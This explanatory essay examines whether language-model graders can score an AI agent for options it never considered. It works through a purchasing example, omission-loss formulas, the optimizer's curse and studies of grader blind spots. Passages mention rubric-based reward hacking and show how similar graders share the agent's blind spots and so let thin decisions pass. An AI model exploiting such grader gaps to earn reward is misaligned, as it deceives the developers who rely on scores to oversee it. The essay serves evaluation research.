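# Can a model grader judge the alternatives an agent failed to consider?

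## Background: the alternatives criterion and model graders

The alternatives criterion is one of six requirements that decision analysts set for a good decision. It requires the decider to choose from a creative and feasible set of options. Analysts wrote it for people, mostly managers, to apply to their own decisions, but it can also be used to assess an AI agent, a system built on a language model that makes choices as it works through a task in many steps. A second language model, the grader, often does this by reading what the agent wrote and scoring it. To score an agent on this criterion, the grader has to know which good options the agent had, including those the agent never wrote down.

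### Decision quality

Decision analysts judge a decision by what the decider knew, or could have found out, at the time. *Engineering Good Decisions* (INFORMS, 2026) honours Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, as a founder of the field. Stanford Engineering reported his view that nobody can rate a decision by its outcome. Chance also affects outcomes, and *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) gives the example of someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely but has still decided badly.

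The three are consultants at Strategic Decisions Group, and their book *Decision Quality* (2016) sets out the six requirements. An appropriate frame defines what the decision is about. Creative alternatives are what the decider can do, relevant and reliable information is what the decider knows and believes, and clear values and tradeoffs are what the decider wants. Sound reasoning uses these to reach a choice, and commitment to action ensures the choice is carried out. Their firm earns its income from the method, which is a reason to discount their claim that some companies miss out on half or more of a decision's potential value, but the definitions don't depend on that claim.

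Spetzler and colleagues compare the requirements to the links of a chain, since a decision can be no better than the weakest of them. The classroom guide *Creative Alternatives* applies this to options: "We can't choose an alternative we haven't thought of!" This is close to a truism, because careful reasoning over a poor set of options can at best find the best one in that set.

According to Spetzler and colleagues, the options in a good set differ in ways that matter, cover the range of what is possible, and are all real contenders, with no decoys added to make a favourite look better. Each option must be feasible, meaning the decider controls it and can carry it out. There should also not be too many. Four options are probably better than three, but twenty are not necessarily better than four, because someone has to analyse and compare them all.

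Bickel (2020), in a set of teaching slides titled *Decision Quality*, shortens the requirement to "Creative, Doable Alternatives". The two adjectives can conflict, because an option that nobody has thought of often looks undoable at first. Spetzler and colleagues describe a planning team at a multinational that held back a strategy it thought too wild for conservative bosses. The bosses took an interest, and the analysis gave the strategy four times the potential value of any other on the list. This is one anecdote from people with a method to promote, but it suggests that an assessor should be slow to reject an option as unrealistic.

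A decider could go on looking for options forever, so the requirement needs a stopping point. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) gives each requirement a scale from 0 to 100%, on which deciders mark how good their work is so far. At 100%, further improvement would take more effort than it is worth. A decider who stops at four options can therefore score 100% if a fifth wasn't worth the effort of finding it. Spetzler and colleagues state the same rule, but it is not quite consistent with their claim elsewhere in the essay that when the options on the table are weak, finding better ones is "always worth the time and effort". The stopping rule is the one to keep, because without it no decider could ever reach 100%.

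The rule gives two definitions when applied to an agent. An available option is one the agent could have carried out, given its powers, permissions and information at the time. An option worth weighing is an available option whose expected gain over the best option the agent considered outweighs the time and effort of finding and assessing it. That time and effort varies a good deal within a single decision. A language model can list ten more ideas in seconds, but checking whether one of them would work may mean sending an inquiry and waiting a day for the reply.

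### A late supplier

Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a manufacturer, and a supplier reports that a shipment of parts will arrive three weeks late. The agent's record shows that it weighed waiting, bringing the parts in by air freight, and cancelling the order. These three options are its considered set. It picks air freight. The table adds three options that the agent did not think of. The values are invented and use an arbitrary scale. Each is the option's expected value, given the information the agent could have had when it decided.

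| Option | Value | In the considered set? | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the shipment | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Air freight | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel the order | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Serve customers from shop stock | 62 | No | Yes |
| Split the order with a second supplier | 70 | No | Yes |
| Redesign the product | 90 | No | No, it would take too long |

Air freight is the right choice among the options the agent considered, and the reasoning behind it may be faultless. The decision is still weak, because shop stock would have been worth 7 points more than air freight and the second supplier 15 more. Analysts can call such a difference the omission loss. Both options were worth considering, since the agent could have found them with little effort by checking the stock levels and messaging another supplier.

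The redesign has the highest value in the table, but it does not affect the score because the agent could not have finished it in time. A grader that penalizes the agent for missing it is as wrong as one that overlooks the second supplier. The agent also loses no marks for failing to compare a second air carrier if the comparison would have taken an hour and saved a fraction of a point. *Creative Alternatives* lists both errors, options that are not doable and too many minor variations, among its traps for human decision-makers.

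Later events don't change the assessment of the decision either. If the air freight lands early and the second supplier unexpectedly goes bankrupt a week later, the agent was lucky, but its decision still left 15 points unclaimed.

An agent may miss alternatives because it framed the problem too narrowly. Waiting, air freight and cancelling are all answers to the question of what to do about this shipment. Shop stock and the second supplier become options once the question is how to keep customers supplied. Spetzler and colleagues ask for the full range of choices "within the context of how we've framed the problem", so a set of options can be complete within a narrow frame and still be poor. A grader that scores the six requirements separately could penalize this mistake under both framing and alternatives, or under neither.

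### Graders, rubrics and rewards

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three kinds of grader. Code can run a fixed test, such as checking whether a flight reservation exists in a database at the end of the task. Human experts give the most trusted judgments, but they are slow and expensive. A model grader is a language model with instructions for scoring. It can grade open-ended work, but its scores vary from run to run, and developers have to check them against human scores. A fixed test can't determine whether an agent overlooked a good option in an open-ended task, and experts can't read thousands of decisions, so in practice model graders apply the alternatives criterion.

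OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is phasing out, describes how a developer writes a prompt with slots for the model's answer and, if there is one, a reference answer. The grader returns some steps of reasoning and a number within a fixed range. That number serves as the score in an evaluation and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anything the grader fails to notice during training therefore has no effect on what the agent learns.

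Developers usually break the judgment into a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version. The rubric for one prompt is a set of pairs (c₁, w₁), …, (c_d, w_d), in which each c is a criterion and each w its weight, positive for a desired property and negative for a fault. For each criterion the grader returns a judgment g, equal to 1 if the criterion holds of the response and 0 if it does not. The simplest way to combine these is a weighted sum:

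r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d

The paper calls the combined reward a proxy objective, since it stands in for the quality that the developers actually want.

Models often write the criteria as well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to draft 7 to 20 self-contained items for each question in medicine and science, working from a reference answer, with labels ranging from "Essential" to "Pitfall". Unlike a single overall score, these items let a developer see where an answer lost points. *Autorubric* (2026) cautions that such rewards are interpretable, but a program cannot verify them as it can the answer to a sum.

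A weighted sum also conflicts with the chain's weakest-link rule. If an agent scores 90 on five requirements and 30 on its options, the average is 80, but under the weakest-link rule the decision can score no more than 30. A sum lets fluent reasoning make up for a thin set of options. A developer who wants the score to mean what the analysts intended has to take the minimum, or at least report the alternatives criterion separately. Anthropic recommends something close to separate reporting for other reasons, with a separate model grader for each dimension of a task.

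The grader receives the task, the agent's written reasoning and its choice, and sometimes other information. In *MCP-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that use software tools, the grader receives the task description, a more concrete version of the task that the agent never saw, the final solution, a summary of the steps and the list of available tools. The tool list helps with the alternatives criterion because it shows some of what the agent could have done. The summary may make grading less accurate, because if it omits an option that the agent considered and rejected in a sentence, the grader will count that option as missed.

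### A fault that leaves no trace

Most rubric items concern something in the record. For example, Anthropic's sample items for a customer-service agent are that it showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the company policy it had looked up. A grader can find the passage that settles each of these.

Model graders do this kind of work well. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents display, three psychologists scored 100 agent records and were told to apply the rubric exactly as written, using only observable behaviour. The model grader matched them exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Where they differed, the model most often gave full credit for something the psychologists considered half done. This matters for the supplier case, where a careful comparison of three sensible options looks much like complete work.

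No passage in an agent's record settles its score on the alternatives criterion. The purchasing agent's record can contain only true sentences and sound comparisons and still omit the second supplier. At another manufacturer, with empty shops and no second source for the part, an agent could write the same record word for word and deserve full marks. Because identical records can deserve different scores, the grader also needs information about the world in which the agent acted.

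Some rubric items do cover omissions, but they name what might be missing. The grader in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) receives the agent's reasoning along with a list of the key facts and the correct verdict, so it can find a missing fact by comparing two texts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human experts. This result doesn't show how well a grader would do without the list, and under the alternatives criterion it has no list unless somebody has drawn up a reference option set beforehand.

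Test designers don't always know all the options either. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the designers had not thought of. The loophole served the customer better than the expected solution.

Human executives face the same problem when they review projects. In what Spetzler and colleagues call the advocacy/approval trap, a project's champion presents one plan and the executives question its cost estimates and assumptions, but the champion has no reason to mention a feasible alternative. Spetzler and colleagues recommend requiring a proper set of options before anyone argues for one. In their example, a project team in Alberta wanted to extract heavy oil at a remote site with a new steam process and build a refinery beside it. The company's decision board had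 repeatedly rejected the plan and now asked for a wider set of options, including more modest ones. The most valuable option turned out to be extracting the oil with the new process and leaving the refining to other firms.

In their telling, the board only had to see that the set was too narrow and send the team back to work. It did not have to think of that option itself. A grader scoring a finished decision usually has no team to send back. It also judges from outside, whereas the sliding scale was a tool for deciders to rate their own work before they acted, using their knowledge of the business. So the grader itself has to nominate options that may be missing, such as a second supplier, and evaluate whether each one was available and worth weighing.

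## How a missed option becomes a score, and why the grader's own list limits it

To score the purchasing agent's decision, a grader lists options, checks whether each was available, estimates how much better each would have been than the best option the agent considered, and converts the result into a number. A model may do all of this in one pass, but it is useful to separate the steps because options missing from the list make the score too favorable to the agent, while mistakes in the later steps can bias it in either direction.

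### From the agent's record to a comparison

The grader first reads the record to identify the options the agent considered, and even this step takes some judgment. If the agent wrote that shop stock was probably too low and moved on, it did consider shop stock, and any fault lies in its reasoning or its information. The grader then proposes its own options, which for the late shipment might be shop stock, a second supplier and a redesign of the product.

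Planning researchers have a formal version of the availability test. An action is applicable if the conditions it requires hold now, and reachable if some sequence of steps would bring those conditions about. In an example from *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of reasoning about actions, travelling by sea from a place requires the ferry to be there. While the ferry is elsewhere, the action is not applicable, but it may still be reachable if the ferry can sail back. Reachability was one of the two hardest of the benchmark's seven tasks for the models of 2024, though that is weak evidence about current models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a harder version of the benchmark, with 130 problems of each of eight kinds. In one of its set-ups, the model searches step by step and keeps files of visited states and dead ends. A grader could test the second supplier similarly,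 by asking whether the agent may split orders, whether that supplier makes the part, and whether it can deliver in under three weeks.

Benchmark problems of this kind state the conditions, but in a purchasing department they are scattered across spending limits, contracts and stock records. The grader can apply the test only if somebody supplies them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much such material matters by changing only what a model judge was given. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge given only this careful reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it cited the one that gave a price range.

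On a benchmark of whether claims agree with their sources, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so a better judge did not make up for the missing source. The researchers work for a company, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the threshold they had set in advance. They studied contradictions between two texts, which are a different kind of fault from a missed option. But a grader judging the purchasing agent also needs the relevant information, and the agent's record alone may not show whether it had the authority to split an order.

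Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. That shortcut is harder to use here because a search for relevant material starts from the claims in the text. If the record never mentions shop stock, nobody has a reason to fetch the stock figures. It is easier to apply their finding that the judge's false complaints fell by about a seventh when it had to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint. A developer could likewise require the grader to cite the permission, contract or stock record that made an option available.

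The grader then values the options that pass the test and compares them with air freight, which puts the second supplier 15 points ahead. Strictly, it should also subtract points for the time and effort of finding and assessing the option. If contacting the second supplier would have taken time worth 2 points, the agent gave up 13 points.

### Three scoring rules

A developer can score this work by counting the options the agent listed, computing the share of a known list that the agent covered, or computing the omission loss. The table applies each rule to five records of the supplier decision. The known list consists of the five available options, and the table leaves out search costs.

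| Options the agent considered | Number listed | Share of known list | Omission loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, air freight, cancel | 3 | 60% | 15 |
| Wait, cancel, air freight with six different carriers | 8 | 60% | 15 |
| Wait, air freight, cancel, shop stock | 4 | 80% | 8 |
| Wait, cancel, second supplier | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| Second supplier only | 1 | 20% | 0 |

Counting's only advantage is that it needs no outside knowledge. It gives the highest mark to the agent that compared six air carriers and missed everything else. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes a similar problem in people. Gettys asked students at the University of Oklahoma to list ways of easing the campus parking shortage. The typical student listed 11.2 actions, but other people rated only 4.4 of them as having any positive value, and only two or three were good enough to be serious candidates.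 Paying students for every action they listed helped little.

Gettys therefore scored people against a known list. His group pooled everyone's answers into a tree, with general ideas as limbs and their variations as branches, and had people rate each one. They added up the values of a student's ideas, starting with the best, and compared the total with the same sum for the whole tree. This deals with the six air carriers, which would all sit on one branch.

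A score based on the share of value covered can still misjudge a decision. In the parking ratings, improving the trolley and bus system came first with 100 points, but only 7% of the students thought of it. A multi-storey car park came second with 77.5 points, and 63% thought of it, probably because the student newspaper had covered it heavily. The ratings of the ten best ideas add up to 616, so a student who listed all of them except the trolley idea would have covered 84% of the value on the list, even though their best idea was 22.5 points below the top one. Listing only the trolley idea would have covered 16%, although the student would have found the best option.

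A known list is also never complete. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, called their pooled tree a lower bound, because more participants would have added more ideas. Under a coverage rule, an agent that finds a good option outside the list gets no credit for it.

Omission loss comes closest to what the analysts care about, because it measures how much the agent lost by considering so few options. Its weakness shows in the last row of the table, where an agent that considered only one option gets a perfect result. That agent may have known the parts market well or may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from one decision. Over a hundred decisions, the lucky agent's average loss will rise. Omission loss also leaves out the value of having a fallback if the second supplier lets the agent down. It assumes that the agent can pick only one option, but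 the university, for example, could have both built the car park and improved the trolley. When options can be combined, the grader has to treat each sensible combination as a separate option.

A loss of 15 points can be turned into a score by measuring how much of the possible improvement over doing nothing the agent captured. If the agent had done nothing, it would have waited for the shipment, which is worth 40. Air freight gained 15 points over waiting and the second supplier would have gained 30, so the agent scores 50%. Dividing the best considered value by the best available value would instead give 55/70, or 79%, but that score depends on an arbitrary scale. If every value were 100 points higher, the same decision would score 155/170, or 91%. The score measured from the baseline stays the same whatever the scale, but it treats losing half of a tiny improvement as harshly as losing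 half of a large one, so a developer should keep the loss next to it.

### Why an incomplete list can only flatter the agent

The table assumed that the grader knows every available option. To see what happens when it does not, write O for the set of available options, A for the considered set and G for the grader's list, and let v(x) be the value of option x. Assume that A contains at least one option and only available ones. The true omission loss is

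L = max v(x) over O − max v(x) over A

The grader can't compute this, because it doesn't have O. It has the options in the agent's record and those it thought of itself, so its estimate is

L̂ = max v(x) over A ∪ G − max v(x) over A

Suppose the grader's values are correct and every option in G was really available. Then A and G both lie inside O, and so does their union. The maximum over a set is at least as high as the maximum over any part of it, so the first term of L̂ cannot exceed the first term of L. The second terms are identical. For the same reason L̂ cannot be negative, since A is part of A ∪ G. Therefore

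0 ≤ L̂ ≤ L

In the supplier case, L is 70 − 55 = 15. A grader that lists shop stock but not the second supplier computes 62 − 55 = 7, and one that lists neither computes a loss of 0. On the 50% scale above, the first grader would give the agent 68%, and the second would give it 100% despite its thin set of options.

Suppose a developer fails every decision whose estimated loss L̂ is above some threshold t. If L̂ is above t, then the true loss L is too, so every failure is correct. But L can be above t while L̂ is below it, so the grader's ignorance can cause false passes but not false failures. The same argument works when the loss accounts for search effort, provided the grader also gets that effort right.

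The error is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best one known to either the agent or the grader, so among the options both miss, only the best one matters. A grader that thinks of the second supplier computes the loss exactly, even if it misses nine mediocre ideas. A grader that lists all nine but misses the supplier may report no loss. Engelmann and Gettys noted the same limit in human decision makers, whose choice can be no better than the best action they thought of, however well they evaluate.

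A reported loss is therefore easier to verify than a clean result, because the grader can name the option and anyone can check whether it existed and what it was worth. A clean result gets the same score whether the agent missed nothing or the grader missed the same option. The grader's confidence that its list is complete may not help much to tell these cases apart. Gettys asked students who had run out of ideas for the parking problem how many good ones remained, and the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. The pooled tree held 25, of which a typical student had found two or three. He suspected that people estimate how many ideas are missing with the same memory processes that failed to produce them. A language model's errors may have other causes, but the result is a reason not to rely on a grader's statement that no options remain.

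The bound depends on both assumptions. A grader that wrongly accepts the redesign as available computes a loss of 90 − 55 = 35, more than twice the true loss, and the agent's score on the baseline scale drops from 50% to 30%. Including the second supplier in the list doesn't correct this, because only the highest-valued option enters the calculation. One unavailable option at the top of the list is enough to make the estimate wrong, so the availability test deserves more care than its place in the middle of the procedure suggests.

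### When rough values invent a loss

The other assumption, that the values are correct, never quite holds. The grader's estimate of what a second supplier would have been worth contains some error. Such errors don't average out over many options, because the grader takes the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples. Suppose several options are all worth the same, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. With two options, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With four the excess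 is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

The effect does not depend on the options being equal, as a short proof by Ben-Haim shows. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the truly best option. The estimate for i is at least as high as j's, and the true value of i is at most j's. So the overestimate of i (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as j's. Since j doesn't depend on the estimates, its overestimate is zero on average, so the average overestimate of i can't be below zero.

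A grader looking for missed options does what Smith and Winkler's analyst does, but after the agent has chosen. Suppose it nominates ten candidates, each really worth 55, the same as air freight, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will be about 70.4. The grader will then report a loss of about 15 points for an agent that missed nothing, as large as the real loss from overlooking the second supplier.

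That calculation assumes the grader knows the value of air freight exactly. If the grader estimates the agent's options with the same error, the best of them will also look too good, and the invented loss shrinks. For example, the agent might consider three options and the grader might add ten, all equally good. The highest of the thirteen estimates would then exceed the highest of the agent's three by about 0.82 standard deviations on average, which is still an invented loss of about 8 points.

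The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ in value, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the case of three options whose true values are equally spaced. The average overestimate is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the spacing is one standard deviation, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when it is two. A grader's estimate of a missed option is therefore somewhat trustworthy if the option is well ahead of the others, but suspect if it was chosen as the best of many similar candidates.

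Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the grader overestimates customer demand, it will overvalue both air freight and the second supplier, and most of the error cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Optimism about untried options does not cancel, because the agent's record details the cost and delays of air freight, while the grader's reasoning may describe the second supplier in only one optimistic sentence.

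A developer might instruct the grader to be more sceptical about its own suggestions, but this deals with only part of the error. Even an unbiased grader would still report losses that aren't real, because choosing the most favourable of several estimates tends to select one that is too high. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) separates this selection effect from general optimism, using 5,610 decisions on transport projects with between one and 33 options each. In its model, optimism accounts for about 24% of the total cost overrun of $2.77 billion, and selection accounts for the rest. The split could be quite different for a language model that estimates the value of purchasing decisions.

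Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate, the value one would expect before looking at the option in detail. Suppose the prior estimate for a newly nominated option is 55, give or take 10 points, and the grader's own estimates are also off by about 10. The two then get equal weight, so an estimate of 70.4 falls to 62.7. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions this requires. For a grader, they could come from similar past decisions in which people later checked the missed options, but few developers will have such a record. An easier step is to have the grader pick its best candidate in one run and value it afresh in another. This removes the part of the error that varies from run to run, but not errors that the model repeats in every run.

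The curse also limits the benefit of listing more alternatives. A longer list is more likely to include the second supplier, and a model can write thirty candidates almost as easily as ten. But with thirty equally good candidates, the highest estimate is on average 2.04 standard deviations too high. Unless the grader also estimates the value of the additional candidates carefully, a longer list replaces false passes with false failures.

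### The detection rate that matters

A grader's recall, the share of all valuable options that it can name, can be a poor measure of how often it will miss an agent's omissions. A grader that names 80% of all valuable options may catch a very different share of the ones the agent failed to consider.

Suppose there were 100 valuable options across many decisions, the agent listed 80 of them, and the grader listed 95% of those 80.

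| | Grader lists it | Grader misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent found it | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Agent missed it | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The grader names four of the 20 options the agent missed. Its conditional detection rate, the chance that it names a valuable option given that the agent missed it, is therefore 20%. Nearly all of its recall comes from the 76 options in the top left corner, which don't help find omissions because they are already in the agent's record.

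In general, let a be the share of valuable options that the agent finds, r the grader's recall, and q the share of the agent's finds that the grader also lists. The conditional detection rate is then

d = (r − qa) / (1 − a)

Here the formula gives d = (0.80 − 0.95 × 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.20. If the grader's omissions were independent of the agent's, q would equal r and d would be 80%. The difference comes from the overlap q, which can't be determined from recall. Recall can even rise without improving detection. If the grader learned to list the four options in the top right corner, its recall would rise to 84%, but its detection rate would stay at 20%.

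Studies that compare model graders with people usually report agreement with human rankings rather than d. *Catching One in Five* (2026) observes that this agreement does not show what a grader misses. To measure d, a developer needs to collect decisions in which the agent is known to have missed a valuable option and count how often the grader names that option.

A low detection rate also distorts averages. If the agent always misses one option worth 15 points, and the grader names it a fifth of the time, the average reported loss is 3 points. A developer who knows the detection rate, d, can correct for this across many decisions. *Catching One in Five* points to the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating the true frequency of a condition from an imperfect test. If the grader flags 10% of decisions, catches 20% of real omissions and never raises a false alarm, then half of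 all decisions contain an omission. If it also flags 5% of the sound decisions, the share is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05), or a third. The correction doesn't identify which unflagged decisions contain omissions.

### A grader that resembles the agent, and one that is weaker

The overlap is likely to be greatest when the same model serves as agent and grader. In the extreme case, the grader lists exactly the options the agent considered, so G adds nothing to A and the estimated loss is zero however much the agent overlooked. In practice the two lists will differ somewhat. The grader has a different instruction, can focus entirely on finding omissions, and may have information that the agent never looked up. Random variation between runs adds a few more candidates. How much these differences improve the estimate has to be measured, and the improvement may be small.

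Using another company's model as the grader would not solve this problem, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised the agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so changing developers would remove little of it. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even across developers.

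Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, later found correlated errors among judges built on frontier models too, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them between language models and another type of automated judge. The second paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and reading criteria too literally, but says its data cannot separate them. None of this work measured missed options. Picking the same wrong answer from a short list is different from failing to think of a second supplier, so these figures make a high overlap plausible but don't show how high it is.

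Similarity to the agent also affects how a grader values what it reads. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and part of the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. A grader similar to the agent could therefore both omit shop stock and overrate air freight. Overrating air freight would shrink the estimated loss even when the grader did name the better option.

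A weaker grader is not necessarily worse at listing missed options. Suppose it knows only 60% of the valuable options, but its gaps are unrelated to the agent's. Its detection rate is then 60%, three times that of the grader with 80% recall in the table. It is doubtful that real weaker models have such independent gaps. A small model may know only a subset of what a large one knows, in which case it would list almost nothing the agent had missed.

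The weaker grader's other handicap depends on how the developer uses its list. Kim and colleagues showed that when a judge marks others against its own answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones, since it can't reward a correct answer to a question it got wrong. A coverage rule that uses the grader's own options as the known list has the same defect, and would penalise an agent that found the second supplier but skipped three of the grader's poorer options. The formula for L̂ avoids this by including the agent's options in the comparison alongside the grader's. The second supplier can then earn credit without being on the grader's list, provided the grader values it correctly. But the scores still can't distinguish between good agents that differ only in options better than any on the grader's list. If the best option on that list is shop stock,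 the grader will report no loss for an agent that found shop stock and no loss for one that also found the second supplier, although the first gave up 8 points.

A weaker model will probably also make more mistakes about whether an option was available and how valuable it was, and these mistakes produce false failures. Its suggestions could still be useful if a more capable model or a person checked them before they counted against the agent.

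### Options visible only in hindsight

All of this assumes that O is the set of options open to the agent when it decided. A grader usually works later and may know more. The agent's record often continues past the decision and shows the outcome, and if the decision is an old one, the outcome may be in the grader's training data. For example, two days after the agent books the air freight, another customer might cancel an order and free up a batch of the same parts. Buying that batch was not possible when the agent chose, so, like the redesign, it is not in O, even though it looks in hindsight like an excellent option that the agent missed. Once G includes such options, the bound no longer holds.

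Other cases are less clear, because the option existed but the agent could not know that it would work. For the manufacturer with empty shops and no second source for the part, the best option in sight was air freight, worth 55. A parts broker has a one in ten chance of having some in stock. If it does, the outcome is worth 85. If not, the agent has lost a day and falls back on air freight, now worth 53. Asking the broker first therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 53 = 56.2.

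The omission loss is 1.2 points, whether or not the broker turns out to have had the parts in the warehouse. Deducting 30 points because the parts were there would make the agent's decision look far worse than it was, and deducting nothing because the warehouse was empty would be a smaller error in the other direction. For other facts the agent could have checked, the grader can likewise treat the inquiry as the option and give it an expected value.

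A grader that judged by outcomes would count losses where the agent had made no mistake, even if it knew every outcome perfectly. Smith and Winkler treat the realised value of an option as a random draw around its expected value. If ten options have the same expected value and their outcomes vary independently and normally, the best outcome will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above that value. The highest of ten noisy estimates is too high for the same reason. The grader would therefore find that almost every agent had missed a better option.

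A developer can reduce the problem by ending the record at the moment of decision and giving the grader the permissions, prices and stock levels as they stood then. The rule about citing evidence also helps if the grader may cite only documents the agent could have opened at the time. Outcomes the grader learned in training are harder to remove, so recent or invented decisions make safer test cases than famous ones.

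## Evidence that model graders overlook omissions

A grader can miss the second supplier for two reasons. It may have no information that the order could be split, perhaps because nothing it has read suggests that another firm makes the part. Or it may be able to list the second supplier when asked how to handle a late shipment, but still fail to detect that this option is missing from the agent's comparison of three others. A better prompt may help in the second case, but it can't help in the first.

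The conditional detection rate d can be split along the same line. Let k be the chance that the grader would list a valuable option when asked directly, given that the agent missed it. Let n be the chance that the grader raises such an option while grading, given that it would have listed it. If it never raises an option that it could not have listed, then

d = k × n

If a grader can list half of the options an agent missed, but raises only 40% of those while grading, it detects 20% of the missed options. Even if it raised every option it could list, it would detect only 50%. Researchers have mostly studied the ability to list missed options and the tendency to raise them separately, and they have used exam questions, poems and medical notes, not agents' decisions.

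### Grading a question the grader cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a model can mark answers to a question that it gets wrong itself. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Of these questions, 160 were new ones on business and finance, and 40 were on maths and reasoning from an older benchmark. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Models then marked the same answers with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows how closely two of the judge models agreed with the analysts, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement.

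| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a reference answer, both judges did far worse on the questions they could not answer correctly themselves. Giving them their own answers, which were wrong, helped little. With human-written answers, they did as well on these questions as on the others. Human-written answers also mattered more than model size. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

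GPT-4o's agreement without a reference was 0.48 overall but 0.21 on the questions it got wrong. A grader's overall recall similarly doesn't show a low detection rate.

Some of the gap may instead come from judges' tendency to approve answers. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and found the same raw pattern, but traced much of it to this tendency. The judges were good at accepting right answers and bad at rejecting wrong ones, and on average they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they should have. If a judge and the model it grades tend to fail on the same questions, the wrong answers will be concentrated among questions the judge can't answer. Once the study controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases.

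This can't explain the last column of the table, though, where the judges graded the same answers as before and the only change was that they had the solution. Lack of knowledge therefore caused much of the judges' poor grading in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. The habit of approving is a separate concern for the alternatives criterion.

The experiment used questions with a single right answer and judges from around 2024. There are several good ways to handle a late shipment, and a grader may know three of them but not the best. The experiment supports the general point that a grader's knowledge limits its judgment, but it doesn't estimate k for purchasing decisions.

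### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find omissions when the task requires no outside knowledge. They gave a model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked it to list the deleted lines. A very simple program could do this without mistakes. The documents were poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub.

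The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of deleted lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. Gemini scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%.

The researchers also tested the reverse task by inserting lines from the Harry Potter novels into the poems and the code. Three models found the inserted lines with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code. The same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding deleted lines of poetry. The comparison is a little unfair because a sentence from a children's novel stands out in a poem, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

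Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer works by attending to pieces of the text in front of it, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked every gap with the words "missing line". Scores rose by 41.9% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. A row of underscores also helped, but less, and the average gain across both markers was 35.7%. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier for anybody.

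Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Good agents' omissions may therefore be harder for a grader to catch, since a good agent might overlook only one option out of five where a weaker agent overlooks four.

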